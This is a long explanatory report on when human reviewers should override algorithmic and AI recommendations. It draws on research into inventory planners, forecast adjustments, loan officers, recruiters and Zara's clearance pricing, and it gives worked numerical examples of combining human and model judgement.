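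The average score can improve even if nobody benefits from combining their judgement with the model's, for example if weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many people did better with the model's advice than both the model alone and what they would have achieved with only the formula. No one played the same product twice, so they had to compare people who received the advice with people who didn't. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less without the advice, even after replacing their score with the model's whenever the model did better, but only 40% of those with the advice score 0.5 or less. Then at least 30% of people must have gained from the combination. The estimated minimum was 60% for swimwear, 36% for trousers and 30% for the blazer. These estimates are rough, and the true minimum for the blazer could be as low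 as 12%.

The study did not test why occasional guidance worked worse than deciding each order, but the setup suggests two possible reasons. A mistake could continue for several weeks before anyone could correct it. The model also had to turn general advice into a quantity, whereas participants who placed the orders could enter the number themselves. One participant who wrote "be very aggressive since very few orders are arriving" had spotted the problem but did not specify whether to order 100 units or 300.

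The gap between the two arrangements is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or a better way to give instructions could narrow or reverse it.

These scores have limitations beyond the classroom setting and the small, since surpassed language models. The formula did worse on these three products than its overall average of 0.445, so people had more to correct than usual. The benefit of combining methods also depends on the model. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini the formula's order raised its score only from 0.460 to 0.461 across the full set of problems.

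### Car-parts buyers who kept products on the shelf

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profits at a retailer of replacement car parts in the United States. The retailer's software recommended removing poorly selling parts from particular stores, so its buyers were deciding whether to stock a part rather than how many to order. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

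In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a randomly chosen group of others. It could therefore observe the results both with and without the same override. The main weakness of the Chinese lending study was that researchers had to calculate what the AI's loans would have earned.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which were new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

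Buyers seem to have had useful information about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts from the manufacturer. Manufacturers such as Bosch therefore see which parts are starting to fail before an independent retailer has sold any. Buyers told the researchers that they often discussed these failures with suppliers. Such conversations are less likely to add anything for a part that has been on sale for eight years, because the software already has a long sales record for it.

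The retailer could gain by limiting overrides to new (growth-stage) parts. Suppose these parts bring in 10% of profit, an invented share. Overrides on them would then add about 2.3% to total profit, so overrides on everything else must reduce total profit by about 8% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. Allowing overrides only on new parts would keep the 2.3% gain and avoid the 8% loss.

Buyers may misjudge when to override the software. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM Magazine article by Jen Choi and three co-authors, describes their study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, possibly the one mentioned earlier. Managers overrode 48% of the software's recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the software when they probably should not have, so only about one override in five seems justified. In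 another 10% of decisions, they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

Choi and colleagues found that managers' judgement was more valuable for new products and those with volatile demand, and that managers overrode recommendations for these slightly more often. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers changed 48% of recommendations for the older part, they would change about 50% for the new one.

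Pressure from store owners led to some of the harmful overrides. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones, whose owners worried about cash and suspected that the software was a way to sell them more stock. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock in 7% of cases for the company's own stores and 37% for independent stores. The reductions for independent stores often removed parts that would probably have sold. The managers may have been keeping the owners happy, but their overrides did not reflect better knowledge of demand.

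### Supermarket managers and the busy days

Planners can also improve an order without improving the demand forecast. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) analysed orders for 19,417 product-store combinations at five branches of a supermarket chain. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

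Suppose the software schedules 200 cases for Tuesday and 600 for Friday, and the staff can shelve 400 a day without overtime. Moving 200 cases of tinned tomatoes from Friday to Tuesday means storing them for three more days, but it avoids overtime on Friday. Doing the same with lettuce would be a mistake because it spoils quickly. The managers' actual changes depended on practical details such as how many units came in a case, how fast the product sold and how much shelf space it had.

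The analysis suggests that the managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the software left out. Like the log-truck planners' implicit constraints, these were regular enough for software to learn. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a rule from the managers' behaviour that spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

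Software could therefore make this improvement once someone had identified the missing costs. The rule probably did better because it applied the managers' reasoning consistently, while a manager with thousands of products would sometimes forget or run out of time. However, the study inferred the managers' reasons from patterns in their orders and did not include a trial in which some stores had to follow the original software.

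### Raising and lowering forecasts

At many firms, planners adjust the demand forecast used to set stock orders. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four companies. Planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of them. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

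*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes how much time four companies based in Britain spent adjusting software forecasts. Three of them made medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. The food company's planners changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three manufacturers, all this work reduced the average forecast error by 3.6 percentage points.

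Forecast error here is the gap between forecast and actual sales, divided by actual sales. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and customers buy 580. The software's error is 3.4% and the planner's is 12.1%. Changing a forecast in the wrong direction, as she did, always increases the error.

A change in the right direction can also make a forecast less accurate if it is too large. If the forecast is 100 and sales turn out to be 120, any new forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement. A planner who raises it to 150 is right about the direction but increases the error from 20 to 30.

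*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, gives the share of changes that were in the right direction. A change counts as larger there if it exceeded the median change in the same direction, which at the manufacturers was about 20% for increases and 14% for reductions.

| Change to the forecast | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
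|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Small increases to forecasts at the manufacturers were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners usually have a good reason for a large change, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Small changes often had weaker reasons. Some planners seemed to make them to show that they were doing their job, or to hedge when they were unsure about a piece of news. People also easily find explanations for random movements in a sales graph, and in review meetings the planners often studied the latest movements closely while ignoring older data.

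Planners were too optimistic when they raised forecasts. They had to estimate how much a promotion would add to sales, often with sales and marketing colleagues present. The researchers checked whether the promotions had raised sales a month later than expected, which would make the higher forecasts early rather than wrong, but found no sign of this.

The draft's figures also show that a few very bad increases accounted for much of the added error. When manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. When they lowered a forecast, both measures improved, and the average fell from 46.9% to 26.6%.

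If the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the remaining changes would have reduced the average error by about 9 points instead of 3.6, measured across all the forecasts that planners had changed. Fildes and Goodwin calculate a reduction of over 20 points, but their figure is an average over downward changes only. They do not recommend a ban, which would stop a planner from adding 300 cases that a customer had already ordered.

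A ban on small changes looks even less useful. The draft tested the effect of blocking the smaller half of all changes, using data set aside for the test. At the manufacturers, this raised the average error for both increases and reductions. Many small reductions had been in the right direction, and blocking small increases did nothing about the large, over-optimistic ones. Halving every increase worked better and cut the median error on those forecasts from 21.7% to 18.1%. The best argument against small changes is probably that they take time.

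### When a forecast is really a stock target

When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. This doesn't necessarily mean they predicted demand badly, because Fildes and Goodwin found that they often entered the amount of stock they wanted to hold and called that a forecast too. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, for example, they might enter 550 in case sales were unusually high.

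Raising the forecast to guard against shortages can cause the company to add a safety margin twice. In the bottled-water example, the base-stock rule covers two weeks of average demand, at 50 cases a week, and adds about 20 cases for safety. If the planner raises the forecast to 60, the target rises from 120 cases (2 × 50 + 20) to 140 (2 × 60 + 20). Her margin is then 40 cases, twice what was intended, and a manager who looks at the forecast will think that sales are growing. If she wants more protection against shortages, she should change the safety factor and leave the forecast at her best estimate.

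### Which improvements are likely to last

Most of the helpful changes in these studies had a reason that someone could state and check, such as that the haulier had lost the shipment, the supplier was selling more of a new part, or the staff could not unpack 600 cases on a Friday. A wish to keep a store owner happy or general confidence about next month gave a planner no information about how many units customers would buy.

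A feeling that a promotion "should go really well" is a poor reason to raise the water forecast. A customer's order for 300 extra cases for its promotion on 12 June is a better one, because the planner knows the quantity and the date and can remove the increase afterwards. She still has to check that the forecast doesn't already include the promotion, as it might if the same customer ran one last June.

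Some of the planners' success in these studies may also have come from poor software. At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than the software's forecast. The manufacturers had not tuned their forecasting methods properly either. Better software would leave planners with fewer mistakes to correct, so a company that wants to know what its planners add should compare them with a well-maintained forecast.

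Language models are likely to take over some of the planners' current work. In the classroom experiment, people and the model had essentially the same facts, and Baek and colleagues concluded that people helped through the same kind of reasoning as the model. Both noticed seasons, shifts in demand and lost orders, but not always in the same weeks. As models miss fewer of these, people will have fewer mistakes to catch. The results for the blazer already hint at this. The model did well on that product, and the average participant with its advice did no better than the stronger of the two alternatives, the model alone or a person with only the formula.

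The car-parts buyers had a different advantage, which was that they learned things from suppliers that the software had no access to. A more capable model would still lack this information unless the buyers wrote it down. If they did, a model might well use it more consistently than they do, just as the supermarket rule applied the managers' habits more consistently than the managers did. Someone would still have to talk to suppliers and ring the haulier about the 60 missing cases.

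## When to override, and by how much

The override was easy for the planner who learned that the haulier had lost 60 cases of water. Like Meehl's broken leg, the fact clearly justified it, and the order had to rise by exactly 60 cases. When a reason is weaker or harder to measure, a reviewer has to decide both whether it justifies an override and how large a change it supports.

### A procedure for overriding

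The evidence on loans, forecasts, routes and stock orders supports taking these steps in order:

1. Name the missing fact in a sentence that a colleague could check.
2. Check that the system did not already use the fact, either directly or through other data that reflect it.
3. Judge how strongly the fact bears on the outcome, by asking how much more often it occurs in cases that end well than in similar cases that end badly.
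4. Compare the cost of overriding a good recommendation with the cost of accepting a bad one.
5. Change the recommendation only as far as the fact warrants, and leave the rest of it alone.

A reviewer who gets stuck at step 1 or 2 should normally accept the recommendation.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because a fact can reach the system indirectly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. Contextual information that the AI lacked improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. If a doctor and a program both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate signs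 of disease.

A firm with enough past cases can test whether its reviewers use information that its system lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses human judgement to separate cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. A bank could apply this to lending by taking borrowers its model cannot distinguish and asking a loan officer which ones she prefers. If those borrowers repay more often than the others, she is using information that the model lacks.

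### A loan the model would refuse

Suppose a joinery firm applies for a loan that will earn the bank £8,000 if the firm repays and lose £45,000 if it defaults. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If p is the probability of default, then

expected profit = (1 − p) × 8,000 − p × 45,000

The bank breaks even when p is 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 45,000), or 15.1%. The model estimates the firm's risk at 20%. Lending at that risk has an expected loss of £2,600, so the software recommends refusal.

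The threshold depends only on the costs of the two possible errors. Refusing a firm that would have repaid costs the bank £8,000 in lost profit, and lending to one that defaults costs £45,000. If the two costs were equal, the bank could lend at any risk of default below 50%. Because a default costs more than five times as much as a missed good loan, the officer has to be about 85% sure of repayment before lending. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe hiring in the same way, with one cost for turning away a good worker and another for taking on a bad one.

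The joinery's receipts collapsed in the spring. The owner explains that his largest customer had a fire and postponed a big job, and the officer confirms with the customer that work will restart next month. The model used the collapse but had no data on its cause. Suppose that among borrowers the model gives a 20% risk of default, officers can verify an explanation like this for 60% of those who go on to repay and 30% of those who default. For 100 such borrowers, the numbers are as follows.

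| Borrowers with a 20% score | Repay | Default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Verified explanation | 48 | 6 | 11.1% |
| No verified explanation | 32 | 14 | 30.4% |

The explanation lowers the risk to 11.1%, and the expected profit is now about £2,100. The officer has good grounds to override the refusal.

Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. The odds of default are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Evidence that is twice as common among payers as among defaulters halves the odds to 0.125, a probability of 11.1%. The break-even odds are 8,000 ÷ 45,000, or 0.178. Dividing 0.25 by 0.178 gives about 1.4, so evidence less than 1.4 times as common among payers as among defaulters would not justify approval, even if it is true and relevant.

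The comparison has to be among borrowers with the same score, as with the bakery's nervous owner. If steady customers are equally common among payers and defaulters who were scored at 20% risk, the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 20%.

The officer will rarely know the ratio exactly. She only has to decide whether it is comfortably above 1.4, not defend the number 2, and she can discuss that decision with a colleague using similar files.

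Sturt (2026) uses a similar idea in *The Value of Human Expertise* for decisions with many possible plans. He imagines a company whose local shop earned $21 per customer from its best past range of products. The company believes the shop's manager knows her customers and that no other range would have done much better, but it can't put a percentage on "much". Sturt therefore has the software calculate the least each new range could earn if the old one was within, say, 5%, 10% or 20% of the best possible. The company can then choose a range based on which percentage it finds believable. So far he has tried the method only on stylised numerical examples.

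The 11.1% supports this loan on these terms. It doesn't show that the joinery could repay twice as much, so it is not a reason to raise the amount as well. Changing the terms may also be better than disputing the risk. If a guarantee cut the bank's loss on default to £30,000, the break-even risk would rise to 21.1%. The loan would then be just worth making at the model's 20%, with an expected profit of £400.

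### An explanation nobody has checked

Now suppose the officer hears about the fire but doesn't ring the customer. Like every other applicant, the owner wants the loan and knows that a good explanation helps. If everyone with a genuine explanation gives it, and 80% of the others make one up or stretch the truth, the officer will hear a plausible story from 92% of borrowers who repay and 86% of those who default.

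The ratio is now 1.07 to 1, so the applicant's explanation lowers the risk only from 20% to 18.9%, and the bank would still expect to lose about £2,000 on the loan. The ratio falls below the required 1.4 to 1 once about 30% of the applicants without a genuine explanation offer one anyway. How many do so is unknown, but the officer can't assume that few do when an explanation could get them the loan.

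People can learn to discount unreliable information when they soon find out whether it was true. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1998 experiment in which business students made forecasts with the help of rumours, some of them false. The students used the correct rumours and quickly identified the false ones, but they got feedback sooner than loan officers usually do.

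In the same example, if the officer checks all 100 borrowers and lends to the 54 with verified explanations, the bank makes £114,000 before the cost of checking, or £1,140 per application. Refusing everyone earns nothing, and lending to everyone who offers an explanation loses about £185,000. The bank could spend up to £1,140 per application on checks, which should cover a phone call and an hour reviewing invoices.

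### Weighting two forecasts

The officer had one extra fact to add to the model's estimate. A planner or analyst sometimes has a complete forecast of her own instead, and can combine it with the software's by taking a weighted average. The standard formula for the weights goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Let M be the typical size of the model's errors, P the typical size of the person's (both measured as standard deviations), and r the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The combined forecast has the smallest error variance when

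weight on the person's forecast = (M² − r × M × P) ÷ (M² + P² − 2 × r × M × P)

and the model's forecast gets the remaining weight. Suppose the model's errors are typically 10 cases and the planner's 20, and that the model forecasts sales of 500 cases while she forecasts 600.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the planner | Combined forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 520 | 8.9 |
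| 0.25 | 12.5% | 513 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 500 | 10.0 |

If a forecaster's errors are typically twice as large as the model's but independent of them, her forecast should still get a fifth of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it should get none. Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, which in practice means ignoring her forecast. A planner who studies the same sales history as the software will probably make many of the same mistakes. One who has spent the morning with suppliers may be no more accurate overall, but her forecast is more useful because her errors will have less in common with the model's.

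People tend to give their own estimates more weight than this. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 and their own estimate 0.61. If the planner used those weights and her errors were independent of the model's, her final forecast would have a typical error of 12.8. That is much better than the 20 of her own forecast, but worse than the model's 10. Even an equal split would give 11.2.

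The formula assumes that neither forecast is biased and that the size of the errors is stable. Many planners in the studies by Fildes and colleagues were too optimistic when they raised forecasts, and anyone using the formula would need to remove such a bias first. The weights are also hard to estimate. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that an estimated weight can be further from the true best weight than an equal split is. With 25 past forecasts and a measured correlation of 0.25, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.2 and 0.6. In the example, the planner's proper weight could then be between zero and nearly a quarter. That range rules out an equal split but is too wide to choose between 10% and 20%.

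### Why splitting the difference goes wrong

A fixed weight can be right on average and still wrong for most individual cases. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and the planner forecasts 160 for each. Her forecast for the first product is high because she reacted to last month's sales, which the software has already used. For the second, a customer has just told her about an extra order for 60 units. If she averages the two forecasts each time, she enters 130 for both products, when the better answers are 100 and 160.

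Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this habit naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. A person with this habit averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not she knows anything the algorithm doesn't. She therefore follows the algorithm too closely when her private information is valuable and not closely enough when she has none.

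The researchers tested for this habit in an online experiment where participants saw an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and then made their own. Participants tended to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. People became better at judging how to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to change a prediction only because of private information, which reduced error by 34%.

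These results support steps 2 and 5 of the procedure. A planner who can see that a forecast uses past sales, prices and the calendar, but not customers' orders, knows to add the extra 60 units and ignore her impression of last month. Real planners face a harder task than the participants did, because they are rarely told which information is private.

### Asking only for what the software lacks

A firm can also get better answers by changing the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared two ways of using a person's judgement as an input to an algorithm. A firm can ask for a direct forecast, which is the person's own estimate of sales, or for a private information adjustment, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it didn't use.

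A perfectly consistent planner would reveal the same information whether the firm asked for a direct forecast or only for her private information, but a real planner may read the same sales history as 480 units on Monday and 530 on Thursday. A direct forecast mixes this random error with her private information, and the algorithm can't separate them. Suppose her reading of the sales history varies by about 30 units and her estimate of a promotion's effect by about 10. If the algorithm has to infer the promotion's effect from her direct forecast, the two errors combine to √(30² + 10²), or about 32 units. If the firm asks only about the promotion, the error is about 10 units.

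Ibrahim and colleagues proved in a simplified model that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions whenever people make random errors. The advantage grows as people make larger errors in using data the algorithm already has, and shrinks as they make larger errors about what only they know. In the example, if her estimate of the promotion were also off by 30, the error would be 30 when asking for the adjustment and 42 otherwise, so asking for it would help less. Experiments with students and with online workers supported these predictions.

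In this arrangement the algorithm makes the final forecast, but a reviewer who has the final decision can ask herself the same question. She can ask what the software doesn't know and how many units to add or subtract for it, instead of what she thinks sales will be. The slider in the trade-credit experiment by Costello and colleagues worked similarly.

### Whether the combination beats the better party

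Research on many other tasks suggests how often a person advised by an AI does better than the person or the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

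Measuring the differences in standard deviations makes tasks with different scoring comparable. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The planner who gives her own forecast too much weight shows how both can happen at once. The second comparison is demanding, though, because a firm doesn't always know in advance which of the two will be better.

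The average also combines opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, participants used the same AI design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

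Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. The participants were 55% accurate at spotting fake reviews, barely better than chance, and were presumably no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Later work has changed this picture less than progress in AI might suggest. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the losses might be fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35. The second estimate is based on only 54 experiments, since most studies didn't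 test the AI alone, and it drops to 0.20 without the outliers.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The researchers describe their own checks as small, and an error in an early stage could affect all later stages.

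The 2024 analysis found that explanations from the AI made no measurable difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people improved more when the AI gave them. The later analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but only three experiments in the earlier analysis had tested this. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments differed in other ways too, so these findings are worth following up but don't establish causes.

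A system's stated confidence may help if it tends to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no difference on average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), however, compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed greatly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People who worked with the AIs that did this better were more likely to end up more accurate than both the AI and their own unaided judgement.

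Another approach is to give advice only where it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess asked participants to make 25 hiring decisions each and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. Participants who received its advice did better than unassisted participants and better than any of the algorithms alone. The applicants were hypothetical, but the result shows that a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, even when the person makes the final decision.

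Agarwal and colleagues drew the more drastic conclusion that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the predictions could be corrected, it would be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. A bank could apply a version of this by following the model on applications where the officer has learned nothing new and relying on her judgement where she has. Participants judging hotel reviews had only the text and could not make enquiries, so their results are a poor guide to what the officer can add after speaking to the joinery's customer.

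## Why reviewers err, and how to design the review

The joinery's loan officer overrode the software because she knew why the firm's receipts had collapsed and had checked the explanation with its customer. Reviewers have such useful information for few applications. They spend most of their day on recommendations that are already right, and they have to catch the occasional wrong one without making the others worse.

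### Accepting too much and changing too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount that output even when it is more accurate than the person's judgment. The same loan officer can show both. She might approve forty loans on the software's recommendation with little checking, then override the software on the forty-first because its assessment of a similar borrower was wrong last year.

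Banks have begun to worry about automation bias. In *Another potential AI problem*, a June article in the trade newspaper American Banker, Crosman (2026) reported that bank leaders feared that staff who check usually accurate models would become complacent, because bored reviewers stop noticing mistakes.

Automation bias shows up in the records as near-total approval within seconds. If an officer accepts 398 of 400 recommendations and typically takes six seconds over each, she can't have read the files. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 98% of recommendations if only 2% were wrong. The time she spends on each case and whether she opens the documents are better evidence.

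Algorithm aversion tends to show up as frequent small changes with no stated reason, such as an officer lending £38,000 instead of £40,000 or a planner raising a forecast from 500 to 510. It can also be much more open. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding new stock software more than 80% of the time after a year. But frequent overrides don't prove aversion. The log-truck planners changed routes every day because the software lacked rules they had to follow.

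### When only 2% of recommendations are wrong

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 3% of the right ones. She removes 12 errors but adds about 29 (3% of 980), so the firm ends up with about 37 errors instead of 20.

Her work can still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more expensive than the ones she makes. Review pays only if

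cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a needless override > errors added ÷ errors removed

In this case the right-hand side is 29.4 ÷ 12, or about 2.5. The ratio rises steeply as the software improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors removed | Errors added | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 0.95 |
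| 20 | 12 | 29.4 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 3 | 29.9 | 9.95 |

Suppose the 1,000 recommendations are delivery stops. If the dispatcher misses an error, the van is turned away at the gate and has to make a second trip, which costs £90. A needless change adds £30 of driving. The cost ratio is 3, so review saves slightly more than it wastes. The dispatcher saves £1,080 by catching errors and wastes £882 on needless changes, a net gain of £198.

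The reviewer's time also costs money. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. At that speed 1,000 stops take 20 hours, so the gain comes to £9.90 an hour, which probably doesn't cover his wages.

With the same figures, if the reviewer caught 80% of the wrong recommendations instead of 60%, the required cost ratio would fall from 2.45 to 1.84. If she instead halved her needless overrides, from 3% to 1.5%, it would fall to about 1.2. When errors are rare, requiring a checkable reason for every override may therefore do more good than urging reviewers to be vigilant, as many firms do.

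The 72 seconds is also an average. If she can clear 360 ordinary cases in 30 seconds each, that takes three hours and leaves seven and a half minutes for each of the other 40. But this works only if most of the day's eight wrong recommendations are among those 40.

### Better software and less attention

The table assumes that the reviewer works equally hard whatever the software's quality, but Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that she makes less effort when the software is better. In a simplified version of the argument, a full check always gives the right answer but takes effort, so the reviewer does one only if the recommendation has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With software that is wrong 12% of the time, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the firm then buys better software that is wrong 8% of the time, she stops checking, and 8% of the final decisions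 are wrong.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea in hiring by paying 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software job and pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. The CVs came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so each CV had a correct answer. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI whose accuracy they knew, and more accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus. The first 12 CVs were for practice.

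The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one. The score out of ten also reflects how confident the recruiters were.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score out of ten | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per CV | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

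Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. Their lead of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, and their lead on the ten-point score is of borderline statistical significance.

The recruiters with the better AI also overrode it when it was right. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. Even those who knew that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases overrode it often enough to get about 15% of decisions wrong. They spent little time on the CVs, as in automation bias, and still rejected good advice, as in algorithm aversion.

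Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, but with the near-perfect AI they did worse than less experienced recruiters because they kept relying on their own judgement. This suggests that a bank should measure its reviewers again after each upgrade, because they may give the new recommendations less attention than the old ones. The experiment lasted about an hour and concerned a different kind of decision, so it doesn't justify buying a worse credit model.

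### Zara's clearance prices

Managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara erred mostly in the other direction. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, software that recommended weekly price cuts during clearance sales raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then gave the software to managers elsewhere and left the final decision to them. In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in countries where franchisees owned them.

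The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so they had no obvious reason to resist the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute much of the resistance to an old rule of thumb of cutting a price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At £50 it would sell 60 and take £3,000, while at £30 it would sell 95 and take £2,850. The software keeps the price at £50, but a manager who sees 40 unsold coats feels something has gone wrong. The median price cut the software recommended was zero, and the median cut the managers chose was about 20%.

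Zara's screen encouraged this habit because it still showed stock levels and the date stock was expected to sell out. In summer 2011 the company added clearance revenue as a percentage of what the stock would have earned at full price. This made no clear difference. A figure of 43, say, means little to a manager who doesn't know whether 43 is good. A year later Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own shops.

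Zara changed everyone's screen at the same time, so this was not a randomised test. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* notes that the managers of Zara's own shops, who served as the comparison group, had begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen. The franchise managers who had followed the software least improved most, by about 15 points, while those who had followed it most dropped by about 5 points. Extreme groups often move back towards the average by chance, so the revenue measure may not explain some of this pattern.

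Following the software more often is useful only if it improves results. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue, but poor sales may also have led managers to cut prices. The pilot is better evidence that Zara's managers overrode the software too much. A company without such a trial should check whether its overrides do harm before trying to reduce them.

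### What the reviewer sees

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment with loan evaluators who received an algorithm's recommendations. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview with Lu, explains where the gain came from. The algorithm was already very accurate, and evaluators improved the results by correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. When they disagreed with it too often, decisions got worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them choose the right cases. If the algorithm recommends refusing a borrower but most of the factors it highlights are favourable, that inconsistency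 is a better reason to look again than a general doubt about algorithms. Evaluators mainly corrected refusals of good borrowers, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

The article describes the loan officers as "encouraged" to evaluate the recommendations critically. But the researchers varied what the evaluators saw, so the experiment doesn't show that telling staff to disagree more would help. The finding on excessive disagreement suggests that such an instruction could do harm.

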